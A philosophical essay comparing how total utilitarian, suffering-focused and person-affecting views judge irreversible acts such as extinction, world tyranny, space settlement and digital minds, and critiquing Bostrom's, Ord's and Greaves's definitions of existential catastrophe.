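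If Lee is right, we have strong reasons to prevent a permanent tyranny or the creation of suffering minds. But his argument from restitution gives no reason to prevent universal childlessness, because it concerns what we owe to people who will exist and doesn't imply that anyone should exist. His standard for a good enough society also wouldn't satisfy most people with suffering-focused views, because it concerns the average life, and the average could be excellent in a society where one person in a hundred suffered severely.

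### Would they have to destroy the world?

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies that anyone able to kill everyone would have a duty to do so, because a dead world contains no suffering. Ingemar Hedenius raised this problem in Swedish in 1955, against his own moral theory, and R. N. Smart published an English version in 1958. Many philosophers treat the argument as decisive.

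Knutsson replies that ordinary utilitarians have the same problem, since they would have to approve of killing everyone, even in a paradise with no suffering, if the beings who replaced them were slightly happier in total. If the new population had more suffering as well as more happiness, a negative utilitarian would object to the killing while the ordinary utilitarian still approved. Knutsson also thinks killing to prevent suffering is less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His reply is a reasonable defence of negative utilitarianism against its main rival, but it does little to help anyone who wants a permanent ban on killing everyone, because it implies that utilitarians of both kinds would oppose the ban in some circumstances.

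Suffering-focused writers give several other reasons not to cause extinction, and some are much more secure than others.

A view about which outcomes are better need not imply that we may do anything to bring them about. Mogensen points out that a lexical view could be combined with independent reasons to preserve humanity. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) revises negative utilitarianism to avoid a duty to end all life. It bases the theory on needs rather than pleasure and pain, and recognises a right to live. Philosophers who accept this right can oppose killing everyone even when it would reduce suffering, but the right gives them no objection to everyone freely choosing to have no children.

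**What would happen afterwards.** If only humans died, there would be more room for wild animals, many of which probably suffer a great deal, and nobody would be left to help them. Intelligent life might evolve again, or aliens might settle the space humans would have settled and cause more suffering there. Knutsson adds that the most feasible way to kill everyone may be with advanced AI, which could then create far more suffering minds as it spread. But a new civilisation might not have time to develop before Earth became uninhabitable. Nobody knows whether there would be more or less suffering overall. In the test act of killing everyone, no other intelligent life ever arises on Earth, so some of these considerations don't apply.

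Althaus and Gloor want people who focus on s-risks to compromise with those who hope for a great future in space, partly because both groups would do better by working together. In *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, Tomasik (2011) advises against opposing other people's hopes of settling space, even though he expects settlement to increase suffering. The benefits of cooperation are a good reason not to campaign for extinction, but they give someone who could kill everyone at once a weaker reason to refrain, because nobody would be left to retaliate. Knutsson describes one argument that would still apply to that person. If the universe is very large, it probably contains many agents who reason in similar ways, so one's own decision to override everyone else's wishes is evidence that others will do the same.

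Someone who finds a suffering-focused view convincing might still be wrong. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests thinking of one's moral views as a parliament in which each view gets votes according to how plausible it is. This gives people with suffering-focused views a reason to preserve some of humanity's options, and other people a reason to spend more on reducing s-risks. It protects less against extinction the more confident someone is in a suffering-focused view, and not at all if they are a strict negative utilitarian with no doubts.

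### The test acts

The verdicts in the table are based on outcomes alone, excluding effects on aliens and wild animals. Many people with these views would also refuse to kill anyone, for the reasons above.

| Test act | Strict view | Lexical view | Weighted view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Good if it prevents more suffering than it causes | Good if it prevents more extreme suffering than it causes | Bad unless the future's suffering, once weighted, outweighs its happiness |
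| Everyone choosing childlessness | As for killing everyone | As for killing everyone | As for killing everyone, but without the early deaths |
| Permanent world tyranny | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if it involves extreme suffering | Catastrophe if most lives are worse than no life at all |
| Unlimited settlement of space | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if any of the suffering is extreme | Catastrophe if w is above (1 − f)/f |
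| Happy digital minds | Neutral | Good | Good |
| Suffering digital minds | Catastrophe | Catastrophe if the suffering is extreme | Catastrophe |
| Ban on leaving the solar system | Good | Good if it prevents extreme suffering | Good only if settlement would be bad |

The strict view gives some surprising rankings. Suppose a tyranny on Earth makes all 10^16 future people there suffer severely. Suppose instead that a mostly happy society of 10^32 people settles space, and one person in a million suffers just as severely. Then 10^26 people suffer, so a strict negative utilitarian would have to prefer the tyranny. Someone with a weighted view would disagree unless their weight was close to a million.

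The verdict on happy digital minds assumes that they are happy and that nobody gives up anything important to create them. In practice, a strict negative utilitarian would oppose creating them if doing so used resources that could have relieved suffering, or if some of the minds might suffer.

People with suffering-focused views are likely to disagree most directly with total utilitarians about the ban on leaving the solar system, which total utilitarians regard as almost as bad as extinction. But even a strict negative utilitarian might have doubts about making the ban permanent. If there is already suffering elsewhere in the universe, humans could never relieve it, and if aliens are settling space, the ban would leave more of space to them.

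## What person-affecting views count as catastrophic

Total utilitarians and people with suffering-focused views disagree about how to weigh the lives of everyone who might one day settle space. Someone who accepts Narveson's slogan about making people happy, not making happy people, thinks we have no reason to bring any of these people into existence just because their lives would be happy.

The slogan permits too much as it stands. Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, considers a third child she could have had but didn't. She thinks having the child and not having it are equally good if the child would have been as well off as possible and nobody else would have been worse off. But if she could have given that same child a better life, the child's being happy enough doesn't excuse the worse one. She therefore limits neutrality to cases where no available alternative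 is better for the extra people.

### Whose interests count

Presentists count only people who are alive now. Necessitarians count people who will exist whatever we decide. Actualists count everyone who will in fact exist, including people who exist only because of what we do. Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, gives the example of a bomb with a thousand-year timer. A presentist has no objection to planting it, but a necessitarian objects if it kills people who would have been born anyway.

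Large irreversible acts soon change who meets whom and when they have children, so few of the people born a century later would have existed regardless of what we did. Presentists and necessitarians therefore reach nearly the same verdicts on the test acts.

| Test act | Presentists and necessitarians | Actualists |
|---|---|---|
| Killing everyone | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| Everyone choosing childlessness | Bad only if the last generation suffers | Bad only if the last generation suffers |
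| Permanent world tyranny | Bad for people now alive and those born soon | Catastrophe if most lives are worse than no life at all |
| Unlimited settlement of space | Neutral | Depends on whether happy lives can offset miserable ones |
| Happy digital minds | Neutral | Neutral |
| Suffering digital minds | Neutral | Catastrophe |
| Ban on leaving the solar system | Nearly neutral | Nearly neutral |

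Person-affecting views have implications for suffering digital minds that are hard to accept. None of those minds exists yet, and none would exist if we refrained from creating them, so presentists and necessitarians have no objection to creating them. Actualists object only if the minds are in fact created. If a permanent prohibition worked, no suffering minds would ever exist, so an actualist could not justify the prohibition by pointing to victims.

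Roberts avoids this by counting the losses of possible people, but only against futures in which those people exist. A miserable child exists in the future where things go badly for it, so its misery counts against that future even if we never bring that future about. A child who would have been happy but is never born also loses something, she thinks, but the loss doesn't count because the child doesn't exist in the future where the loss occurs. This gives the asymmetry a rationale, though someone who thinks all losses matter equally will ask why existence should make this difference.

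### Why killing everyone is worse than dying out

Killing everyone is terrible on any of these views because everyone alive loses the rest of their life. When Lewis wrote, there were 7.6 billion people with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. Very roughly, they would have lost 32.5 years each, or 247 billion years in total.

Lewis used this to estimate what preventing extinction is worth to existing people. He assumed a 1 per cent chance of extinction over the century, spread evenly, and a project that costs $1 billion a year and cuts each year's risk by a hundredth. By his figures, each year of the project saves an expected 330,000 years of life, at about $3,000 per year of life. But he reports a mean of $9,200 and a range of $1,500 to $26,000. The mean is probably higher because he put ranges rather than single numbers into his model, and a few very expensive cases raise the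 average. Even at $9,200, the project compares well with extra health spending in rich countries, but badly with the best global health programmes.

On Bostrom's Earth-only estimate, extinction would mean the loss of 10^18 years of life, about four million times Lewis's total. A presentist and a total utilitarian can both support a ban on killing everyone, but the total utilitarian should therefore be willing to give up far more money and freedom to make the ban slightly more reliable.

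Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, reaches a similar view of extinction from contractualism, roughly the theory that an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it. She considers four objections to extinction: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause existing people pain or death, and traumatise them. She accepts only the last two. On this account, killing everyone is plainly wrong, but if everyone stopped having children, that would be wrong only if it caused enough distress, and people who freely chose it would have little reason to object. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object that merely possible people may have claims to exist.

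James Lenman argued in *On Becoming Extinct* (2002) that humanity will die out sooner or later, so some generation will have to bear the hardships of being the last. He saw no good impartial reason to prefer that this happen later. He thought our reasons to delay it come from our own attachments and from what extinction would do to the people alive at the time.

Jonathan Glover's example of an infertility pill separates these reasons from the value of future lives. The pill makes everyone alive as well off as they could be but leaves them unable to have children. According to Roberts, Jeff McMahan thinks taking it would make the world worse and, since everyone who exists gains, concludes that it must be worse because of the people who would otherwise have had good lives. Roberts replies that those people matter but that their never existing is a loss that doesn't count.

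Samuel Scheffler would question whether everyone alive could gain from the pill. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he imagines learning that Earth will be destroyed thirty days after your peaceful death, and he also imagines a world where everyone has become infertile. He conjectures that in either case, people would lose interest in much of what they now care about, such as the search for a cure for cancer. If he is right, human extinction harms existing people even when it kills nobody early. A generation that chose childlessness might be less affected, and the harm would end when its members died.

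Frick's claim that humanity is worth preserving for its own sake gives a reason to avoid extinction that doesn't depend on the last generation's feelings. He can regard universal childlessness as a great loss even if it deprives nobody of welfare. But humanity would also survive under a permanent tyranny. Owen Clifton, in an abstract reproduced by Queen's University, complains that utilitarians can't explain why postponing extinction matters terribly when the future would be utopian but not when it would be dystopian. The same complaint seems to apply to Frick, unless he wants to preserve the good things people do and not just the species.

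### A gamble on behalf of the living

If death is bad because of the years it takes away, then failing to extend people's lives could be nearly as bad as killing them. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) evaluates the launch of AI far more capable than people from the standpoint of those now alive. He assumes that they have an average of 40 years left without it, and that with it medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Suppose that launching it today has a probability x of killing everyone. Launching still raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97 per cent. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to 33 per cent.

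If waiting would make the technology safer, Bostrom suggests waiting rather than launching at a 97 per cent risk. In his simplest model with delay, one should wait until further delay would lose more expected years of life to ordinary deaths than it would save through safety work. If safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, then by his formula the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent, which takes about nine years from a starting risk of 50 per cent. A total utilitarian who thought 10^16 future lives were at stake would be willing to wait much longer. Bostrom also models people who care less about distant years, or who value each extra year less the longer they live, and both changes usually lengthen the wait.

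On the same assumptions, a permanent ban on superintelligence could be a catastrophe. If a launch were certain to succeed, killing everyone would deprive each person of 1,400 years of life, and the ban would deprive each person of 1,360. A presentist would then have to say that the ban was 97 per cent as bad as killing everyone, much as a total utilitarian says of the ban on leaving the solar system.

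*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* sets aside future generations and digital minds, and Bostrom says the paper doesn't by itself support any policy. A reply in the paper's online discussion, apparently by Bostrom, adds that he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, only that it may belong in a more complicated view. Some existing people would reject the gamble on their own behalf. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls such accelerationism abhorrent and worries that AI will kill him before he turns 65.

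### When nobody is worse off

If a person's parents had conceived a month later, a different egg and sperm would have produced a different person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* explains that protecting the environment changes who is born as well as the conditions they live in, so it very probably makes no particular future person better off than recklessness would have. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, the reckless choice seems to do future people no wrong.

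The same is true of any act large enough to need a permanent prohibition. Suppose that a world tyranny gives its subjects lives just worth living. After a few generations, all of them would be people who would never have existed in a free world, so none could say that the tyranny had made them worse off. On a strict person-affecting view, the tyranny would have harmed only the first generations, however long it lasted.

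Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, distinguishes narrow from wide person-affecting views. In his example, we can create either three people with slightly good lives or three different people with better lives, but the second option is worse for Adam, who exists either way. On a narrow view, we ought to choose the first option, because only Adam has a complaint. On a wide view, we ought to choose the second if the lives it creates are sufficiently better, even though they belong to different people. When the lives in the first option are bad, both kinds of view are likely to favour the second, since people with bad lives also have complaints.

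Someone with a wide view can therefore treat the tyranny as a catastrophe. If 10^16 people live at welfare level 1 when 10^16 others could have lived at level 100, the loss is enormous even if nobody exists in both futures. Someone with a narrow view can object to the tyranny's later centuries only if its subjects' lives are worse than no life at all.

### Creating someone who then has claims

Creating a person is irreversible in an unusual way, because it adds someone whose interests we must then consider. Before a happy digital mind exists, someone who accepts the slogan can build it or not without wronging it. Once it exists, it has a claim to decent treatment that no later decision can undo, since switching it off would be killing it.

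This makes presentism unstable. Suppose people build 800 billion happy digital minds tomorrow. Those minds don't count today, but next week they will be 99 per cent of everyone who counts. If the minds then compete with humans for energy, a presentist will have to side with the minds in most disputes. A presentist who foresaw this might want to ban their creation for the sake of people alive now, even though the minds would be happy and creating them is neutral in itself. The case for the ban would disappear as soon as someone broke it, since the new minds would then count fully.

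### An argument against neutrality

An example that philosophers attribute to Teruji Thomas, perhaps following Tomi Francis, suggests that concern about miserable lives is hard to combine with neutrality about happy ones. It has four outcomes and four possible people. A dash means the person never exists.

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Outcome D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
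| Person 2 | −2 | – | 2 | −2 |
| Person 3 | – | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Person 4 | – | 2 | – | – |

1. B and C have the same number of people at the same welfare levels, so they are equally good.
2. C and D have the same three people and the same total welfare, 9, so D is at least as good as C. Anyone who dislikes D's inequality can raise the third person's 6 until D seems good enough. The other steps still work.
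3. It follows that D is at least as good as B. If B were better than A, D would have to be better than A too.
4. But D differs from A only by adding person 3, who has a good life. If adding happy people is neutral, D is not better than A.
5. So B is not better than A.

That is very hard to believe. B avoids a life not worth living and has two good lives instead, without making person 1 worse off. The argument shows that neutrality about happy lives can stop us from counting the prevention of a miserable life as an improvement, which the other half of the asymmetry was supposed to secure. It doesn't show that the two halves contradict each other. A strict negative utilitarian can reject step 2, since D contains suffering and C doesn't, but most people who hold person-affecting views wouldn't want to adopt that view.

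Thomas's own theory avoids this problem because it concerns which option we ought to choose, not which outcome is better. Given two options, it adds up three things: the effect on people who exist in both, the difference in welfare between equal numbers of people who exist only in one option and only in the other, and the misery of any extra people if their lives are bad on average. It ignores extra people whose lives are good on average.

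On this theory we ought to choose B over A, because a life at 2 replaces a life at −2 and the remaining good life makes no difference. We may choose either option when the choice is between A and D. If person 3 has 7 in D instead of 6, we ought to choose D over B and B over A, but we still needn't choose D over A. Thomas accepts that "ought to choose" may not be transitive in this way. For choices among three or more options, he suggests borrowing methods from voting theory, where majorities can also prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Standard expected utility theory no longer applies in any simple way, but he shows how to extend his theory to risky choices by using expected numbers of people and expected welfare.

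Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, defends the asymmetry by arguing that our reasons to give people well-being depend on their existing. Similarly, we have reason to keep the promises we make, but no reason to make promises just so that we can keep them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, criticise the account but consider it more plausible than earlier ones.

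Frick later added that how good an outcome is can depend on what else was possible. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Mogensen gives the example of Afryea, who has welfare 5 if she is alone. Adding a man with welfare 1 doesn't make things worse if the only options are to add him at that level or not at all. But if both could have had 4, leaving him at 1 is unjust to him, and on Frick's view that injustice makes the outcome worse than if he had never existed. Rankings made with different options available therefore can't always be combined, which blocks the chain from D to B to A. Mogensen objects that outcomes can come about without anyone choosing them, and then there are no alternatives for the ranking to depend on.

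That objection is less serious for a rule about acts, since people choose acts. Frick's idea raises a different problem for a permanent prohibition. If creating a happy but limited being is acceptable only while nobody can give it a better life, then whether doing so is acceptable will change as technology improves, but a permanent rule could not change with it.

### Happy lives that cancel miserable ones

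Nils Holtug argued that the asymmetry favours extinction. If humanity continues, some people will be miserable. Under the asymmetry, their misery is a reason not to create them, but the happiness of everyone else is no reason to create anyone. By the same reasoning, unlimited settlement of space would be a catastrophe even if only one settler in a million suffered.

Mogensen thinks Holtug is wrong to assume that a bad thing plus a neutral thing must be bad. In an example he credits to Francis, one person has welfare 5, and we could add two more people at level 1 each. Neutrality implies that the world without them is not better. Now suppose that one of the two has −1 instead and the other has 5. The same people exist, and the gain seems to outweigh the loss, so this is better than having both at 1. It follows that the world without the two extra people is not better than the one where a miserable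 life and a happy life are added. John Broome calls this kind of neutrality "greedy" and rejects it partly because adding happy people can keep something bad from making the outcome worse.

Thomas reaches a similar conclusion by distinguishing reasons that require an act from reasons that merely justify it. On this view, we aren't required to settle space to create happy lives, but those lives can justify accepting some miserable lives along with them. This avoids Holtug's conclusion, but people with suffering-focused views will object that it allows a trillion people to suffer severely for the sake of lives we had no reason to create.

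Thomas's theory also has a surprising implication for the ban on leaving the solar system. Suppose 10^16 people would live on Earth under the ban and 10^32 would live in space without it, with almost nobody existing in both futures. If the settlers' lives are good on average, the theory compares the 10^16 people on Earth with an equal number of settlers and ignores the rest. If the settlers would be one unit happier on average, the ban loses 10^16 units of welfare, more than a million for each person now alive. If they would be one unit less happy, the theory implies that we ought to impose the ban, at least if people now alive don't lose too much by it.

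## Definitions that leave the values open

Total utilitarians, people with suffering-focused views and people with person-affecting views would each write a different list of acts to prohibit. A rule could instead forbid any irreversible act that destroys most of the value of the future, and let people interpret "value" according to their own moral views. Definitions of this kind are evaluative, because nobody can apply them without a moral view, but they don't specify which view to use. The best-known definitions of existential catastrophe are at least partly of this kind.

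### From "desirable" to "value"

The usual definition of an existential catastrophe, from Bostrom's 2013 paper, covers premature extinction and the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential for "desirable future development". Only the second part contains an evaluative word, "desirable". Premature extinction counts as an existential catastrophe whether or not one thinks it bad, and Bostrom accepts that some extinctions would be relatively benign on some theories of value. He also denies that existential catastrophes are bad by definition, since one might prevent a worse one. He compares the concept to democracy. A black hole clearly isn't a democracy, but some other cases can't be classified without a value judgement.

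Using this definition as the criterion for a permanent prohibition would settle the most disputed case by stipulation. A strict negative utilitarian would have to accept a ban on painless extinction even if she thought extinction would be an improvement.

Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. He uses "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we might give rise to. He focuses on humans because they are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons, not because he thinks only humans matter.

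Both definitions have trouble with a regime that might not last. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian government that takes over the world and leaves only a slight chance of escape. If this doesn't count as an existential catastrophe, we leave out the kind of event we should strive to avoid. If it does count and humanity then escapes, the loss wasn't permanent. They propose instead that an existential catastrophe is an event that causes "the loss of a large fraction of expected value", where value is whatever we care about. Escaping from the regime would then be an "existential eucatastrophe", an event that greatly increases expected value.

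In an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, one reader objected that this definition seemed to rely on a utilitarian idea, or something close to one. One of the two authors replied that what counts as a catastrophe depends on one's moral framework, which seemed appropriate, but that the definition isn't tied to any particular one. One response was that frameworks can disagree about which events are catastrophes, since a new world war might seem good to people who believe in the Rapture. Another complaint was that the definition depends entirely on what "value" means, so that for Christians, proof that their religion was a hoax would count as an existential catastrophe.

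The religious examples are weaker than they look because they mostly concern facts. Whether there will be a Rapture is a factual question, and Cotton-Barratt and Ord use objective probabilities so that merely discovering bad news doesn't count as a catastrophe. But someone who thinks extinction would be good because it would end suffering may agree with everyone else about the facts.

### Greaves's formula

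Greaves turns the idea into a formula. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V] − E[V given C] > α × (E[V] − E[V given X]).

V assigns a number to each way the future could go, according to how good it would be. E[V] is the expected value of the future as things stand, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities. E[V given C] is the expected value if C happens, so the left-hand side is the amount of expected value that C would destroy. X is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The bracket on the right is therefore the difference that humanity's survival makes to expected value, and α is the fraction of that difference that an event must destroy to qualify. Greaves suggests that α might be 0.9, though 0.5 would also be reasonable. Because the formula uses only differences, it doesn't matter where the zero point of the value scale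 is.

Greaves prefers to calculate E[V given C] by asking what would happen if C came about, rather than what C would be evidence of. She imagines a dictatorship that advanced AI has made permanent, though only its inner circle knows this. When everyone else finds out, the future looks much worse to them, but the catastrophe happened when the dictators took over. The discovery isn't a catastrophe, because it doesn't make the dictatorship any more permanent.

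The formula refers to expected value rather than potential because Greaves thinks the most obvious definitions of potential fail. Suppose a world dictatorship has a 1 per cent chance of falling, which she calls a "narrow escape hatch". If humanity's potential is the best future that remains possible, the dictatorship hasn't reduced it, since a free and flourishing future is still possible. Nor does it help to define potential as how well things would go if humanity acted as well as it could, since we worry about dictatorships largely because we don't expect people to act that well. She concludes that the sensible measure of potential weights the value of each possible future by its probability, which is the same as expected value. On this measure, if a free future is worth 100 and permanent dictatorship is worth 0, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 1 and is clearly a catastrophe.

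None of this requires total utilitarianism. Greaves allows that a large enough loss of something other than welfare could count, and that people who reject expected value can substitute another way of evaluating risky prospects. Greaves also suggests that one could use the probabilities that humanity's evidence as a whole supports, but there is no similar way to obtain a V for humanity as a whole.

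### When extinction would be an improvement

If α is 0.9 and a total utilitarian values the expected future at 100 and extinction at 0, an event must destroy more than 90 units of value to be a catastrophe, leaving the future worth less than 10. That seems a reasonable test.

Suppose someone with a suffering-focused view values the expected future at −50 and extinction at 0. The right-hand side of the formula is then 0.9 × (−50 − 0), or −45. An event qualifies as an existential catastrophe if the loss it causes is greater than −45, which includes any gain smaller than 45. Every event that leaves the future worth less than −5 therefore qualifies, even one that doesn't change the future's value at all. A treaty that protected digital minds so well that the future improved from −50 to −10 would also be an existential catastrophe.

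Greaves acknowledges that her definitions pick out very bad events only if early extinction would be enormously bad, which she assumes. She leaves open what benchmark to use if it wouldn't be, because that probably depends on why it wouldn't. That is reasonable in a paper meant to clarify a concept, but a neutral criterion has to work for people who reject the assumption.

Those people needn't be negative utilitarians. The very cautious total utilitarian in Pettigrew's example would also prefer certain extinction to the future we face, so the right-hand side would be negative for them too. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) reach the same result from fairly ordinary intuitions. A future in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy and free lives seems close to the best there could be. Making it ten times bigger wouldn't make it nearly ten times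 better, whereas a hell ten times bigger does seem about ten times worse. There are roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, so the worst possible future would be more than 10^22 times as bad as the best one is good. Anyone who puts the chance of such a hell above one in 10^22 must then conclude that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. MacAskill and Assadi present this as a problem for the view that goodness has an upper limit, not as a reason to welcome extinction.

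Greaves gives the example of someone who thinks extinction wouldn't be bad because humans do so much harm to animals. That person could measure catastrophes against a different benchmark, the value of human lives alone. If human lives are worth 100 and the harm to animals is worth −150, the future is worth −50, but an event would have to destroy more than 90 units of value to qualify as a catastrophe. This benchmark works well for someone who thinks human lives are good in themselves, but not for a strict negative utilitarian, who thinks they have no positive value.

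A more general fix is to use the absolute value of the bracket. For the person who values the future at −50, an event would then have to make things worse by more than 45.

| Effect on the expected value of the future | Original formula | Repaired formula |
|---|---|---|
| Improves from −50 to −10 | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Stays at −50 | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Painless extinction, from −50 to 0 | Not a catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
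| Worsens from −50 to −90 | Catastrophe | Not a catastrophe |
| Worsens from −50 to −100 | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |

The repair removes the absurd verdicts, and total utilitarians who think extinction would be bad can accept it because it doesn't change their verdicts. But it still measures every event against extinction, which is a problem for anyone who thinks the good and bad in the future nearly balance. Suppose 1 per cent of people in a settled universe will suffer, and someone gives their suffering 98 times the weight of happiness. The average value per life is 0.99 − 0.98 = 0.01. If the share who suffer rises to 1.01 per cent, the average falls to 0.0001. The future has then lost 99 per cent of its value, so a change of one-hundredth of a percentage point counts as an existential catastrophe. A total utilitarian who gave happiness and suffering equal weight would think the same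 change had removed about 0.02 per cent of the future's value.

A fixed benchmark, such as the badness of a billion lives of torture, could avoid this. But somebody would have to choose it, and a benchmark that seems enormous to a person-affecting theorist might seem trivial to a total utilitarian who expects 10^32 future lives.

Even where the repaired formula gives sensible answers, those answers conflict between moral views. Painless extinction is a catastrophe by the total utilitarian's values, with a loss of 100. The person who values the future at −50 counts it as a gain of 50, which equals the whole amount at stake, so it is an existential eucatastrophe in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's terms.

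### Whether the definitions carry one worldview

Some critics think these definitions never really left the values open. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that research on existential risk grew out of a "techno-utopian approach" that combines total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and transhumanism. Strong longtermism gives effects on the far future priority in at least some decisions, and transhumanism sees value in exploring ways of living beyond human biology. Cremer and Kemp think few people share this combination of views, and that it is risky to use it to decide which dangers count.

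Cremer and Kemp find their clearest evidence in Bostrom's work, which classifies any permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, a billion years of sustainable and equitable life on Earth without major technological progress would belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war next year. Cremer and Kemp expect many people to find this hard to accept.

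Arepo (2022), in *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, imagines that everyone comes to accept a view on which there is no need to create more happy people, and civilisation therefore stays happily on Earth until the sun dies. On the usual definition of existential catastrophe, adopting that view would itself be one. Arepo strongly favours views on which more happy lives make the world better, but still thinks the terminology should not assume them. A permanent prohibition based on the usual definition could in principle forbid people from changing their minds about population ethics, at least if the change was likely to last.

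The same can happen in the other direction. Arepo points out that if "suffering catastrophe" means suffering on an astronomical scale, then on a sufficiently negative moral view the term would cover a universe full of happy people who occasionally felt briefly sad about their ancestors.

Cremer and Kemp concede that Ord's definition and the one based on expected value are, in theory, more neutral than Bostrom's, but they object to how people use them. For example, Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, and they see no explanation of why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They think an abstract definition can hide such assumptions even from the researcher who makes them. Bostrom's definition at least lets readers see what they are being asked to accept.

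Cremer and Kemp also argue that Ord's plan is circular. He wants humanity to make itself safe first and then reflect at length on what its potential is, but we can't tell whether our potential is safe until we have some idea of what it consists of. They partly answer this by noting that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that an asteroid strike would remove many plausibly good options. They think most people would also agree that we should avoid extinction, but expect far more disagreement about which other futures to protect.

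Bostrom had already given a partial reply in 2013. He admits that he doesn't defend the simplified class of theories he uses, on which lives usually have positive value and their values add up. But he lists other reasons to prevent existential catastrophes. One comes from the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project that deserves our loyalty. We may also have a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us, and many religious believers would think it wrong to destroy what God created. Bostrom also describes a future that he expects almost everyone to reject, in which a small population lives miserably in a wrecked ecosystem and leaves its powerful technology unused.

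These reasons support preventing extinction and collapse, but they offer much less support for calling it a catastrophe if a happy civilisation never leaves Earth. Adams's shared project includes justice, peace, science and the arts, and people could pursue all of these for a billion years on one planet.

In the book-chapter version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp (2024) claim that defining existential risk by loss of value "invariably" ties the field to a particular group's values. As a claim about the word "value", that is too strong, because a Buddhist, a libertarian and a total utilitarian could each use Cotton-Barratt and Ord's definition without adopting anyone else's values. The criticism applies better to Greaves's formula, which uses extinction as its benchmark. That suits people who think extinction is terrible but gives absurd results for people who don't. Bostrom's severity scale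 has a similar limitation. Its worst level, "crushing", covers both death and a permanent, drastic reduction in quality of life. He notes that one could add a "hellish" level for conditions much worse than death but doesn't explore it, although people with suffering-focused views would probably want to start there.

### How large a loss is "drastic"?

Even people who agree about values have to decide how much of the future's value an act must destroy before they prohibit it. Bostrom's definition requires a drastic loss, Cotton-Barratt and Ord's requires the loss of a large fraction, and Greaves accepts that any exact figure for α is somewhat arbitrary. Cremer and Kemp complain that these definitions are too imprecise for two people assessing the same risk to reliably reach the same answer.

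MacAskill and Assadi's deeper objection is that smaller permanent losses can matter more. They imagine that terrorists have acquired biological weapons that could kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, making the future 5 per cent less valuable at all times. If the future without the government is worth 100 if humanity survives and 0 if it goes extinct, its expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it.

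They split the effect of any choice into two parts. The first is the change in the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, multiplied by the value of the future without the choice. Here that is 0.01 × 100, a gain of 1. The second is the change in how good the future will be if there is no catastrophe, multiplied by the probability of avoiding one. Here that is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Anyone who looks only at existential catastrophes will miss this loss. Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, so it favours the government.

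Bostrom could treat this as an exception, since he says that maxipok isn't an absolute principle. MacAskill and Assadi also quote him as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures are either very good or very bad, with little in between. If that were true, hardly any choice would reduce the future's value by just 5 per cent. MacAskill and Assadi doubt that it is. For example, an immortal dictator could run the world well, badly or anywhere in between, and groups with different values might divide up the stars and each keep its share permanently.

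The example of a world government is especially relevant to permanent prohibitions, because a body strong enough to enforce one would have much in common with such a government. If the criterion covers only losses above 90 per cent, it could easily exclude the damage done by the enforcers themselves.

A high threshold also allows large losses to accumulate without any single catastrophe. Suppose four successive irreversible decisions each halve the expected value of the future, reducing it from 100 to 6.25. If α is 0.9 and we judge each decision by the share of the remaining value it destroys, none is a catastrophe, although together they destroy more than 90 per cent of the original value. Conversely, a loss that is small relative to the original value can count as a catastrophe. In the dictatorship with the narrow escape hatch, the takeover reduces the value of the future from 100 to 1,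 and closing the hatch reduces it from 1 to 0. Cotton-Barratt and Ord count these as two existential catastrophes, although the second destroys only about a hundredth as much as the first.

MacAskill and Assadi suggest paying attention to a much wider class of events, which they call "grand challenges". These are events where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of Earth-originating life by at least 0.1 per cent. The low threshold makes sense for their purpose, which is to guide what altruists work on, but it would be a poor criterion for a permanent ban. People who agree that a tyranny would ruin the future may still disagree about whether a particular constitution would make the future 0.1 per cent better or worse. Banning every choice that would cause such a loss would also give the enforcers control over almost all of politics.

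### One rule, several lists of acts

Suppose a total utilitarian, a presentist and a strict negative utilitarian sign a treaty that forbids any irreversible act that destroys more than 90 per cent of the value of the future. The treaty uses the repaired formula, so none of them has to call an improvement a catastrophe. Someone then threatens a war that would kill 99 per cent of people, like the smaller war in Parfit's example. A presentist who measures value by the years of life left to people now alive would call this a catastrophe. A total utilitarian who expects the survivors to rebuild could think the war a terrible crime that leaves most of the future's value intact. The strict negative utilitarian's judgement would depend on how much suffering the war would cause and how much it would prevent.

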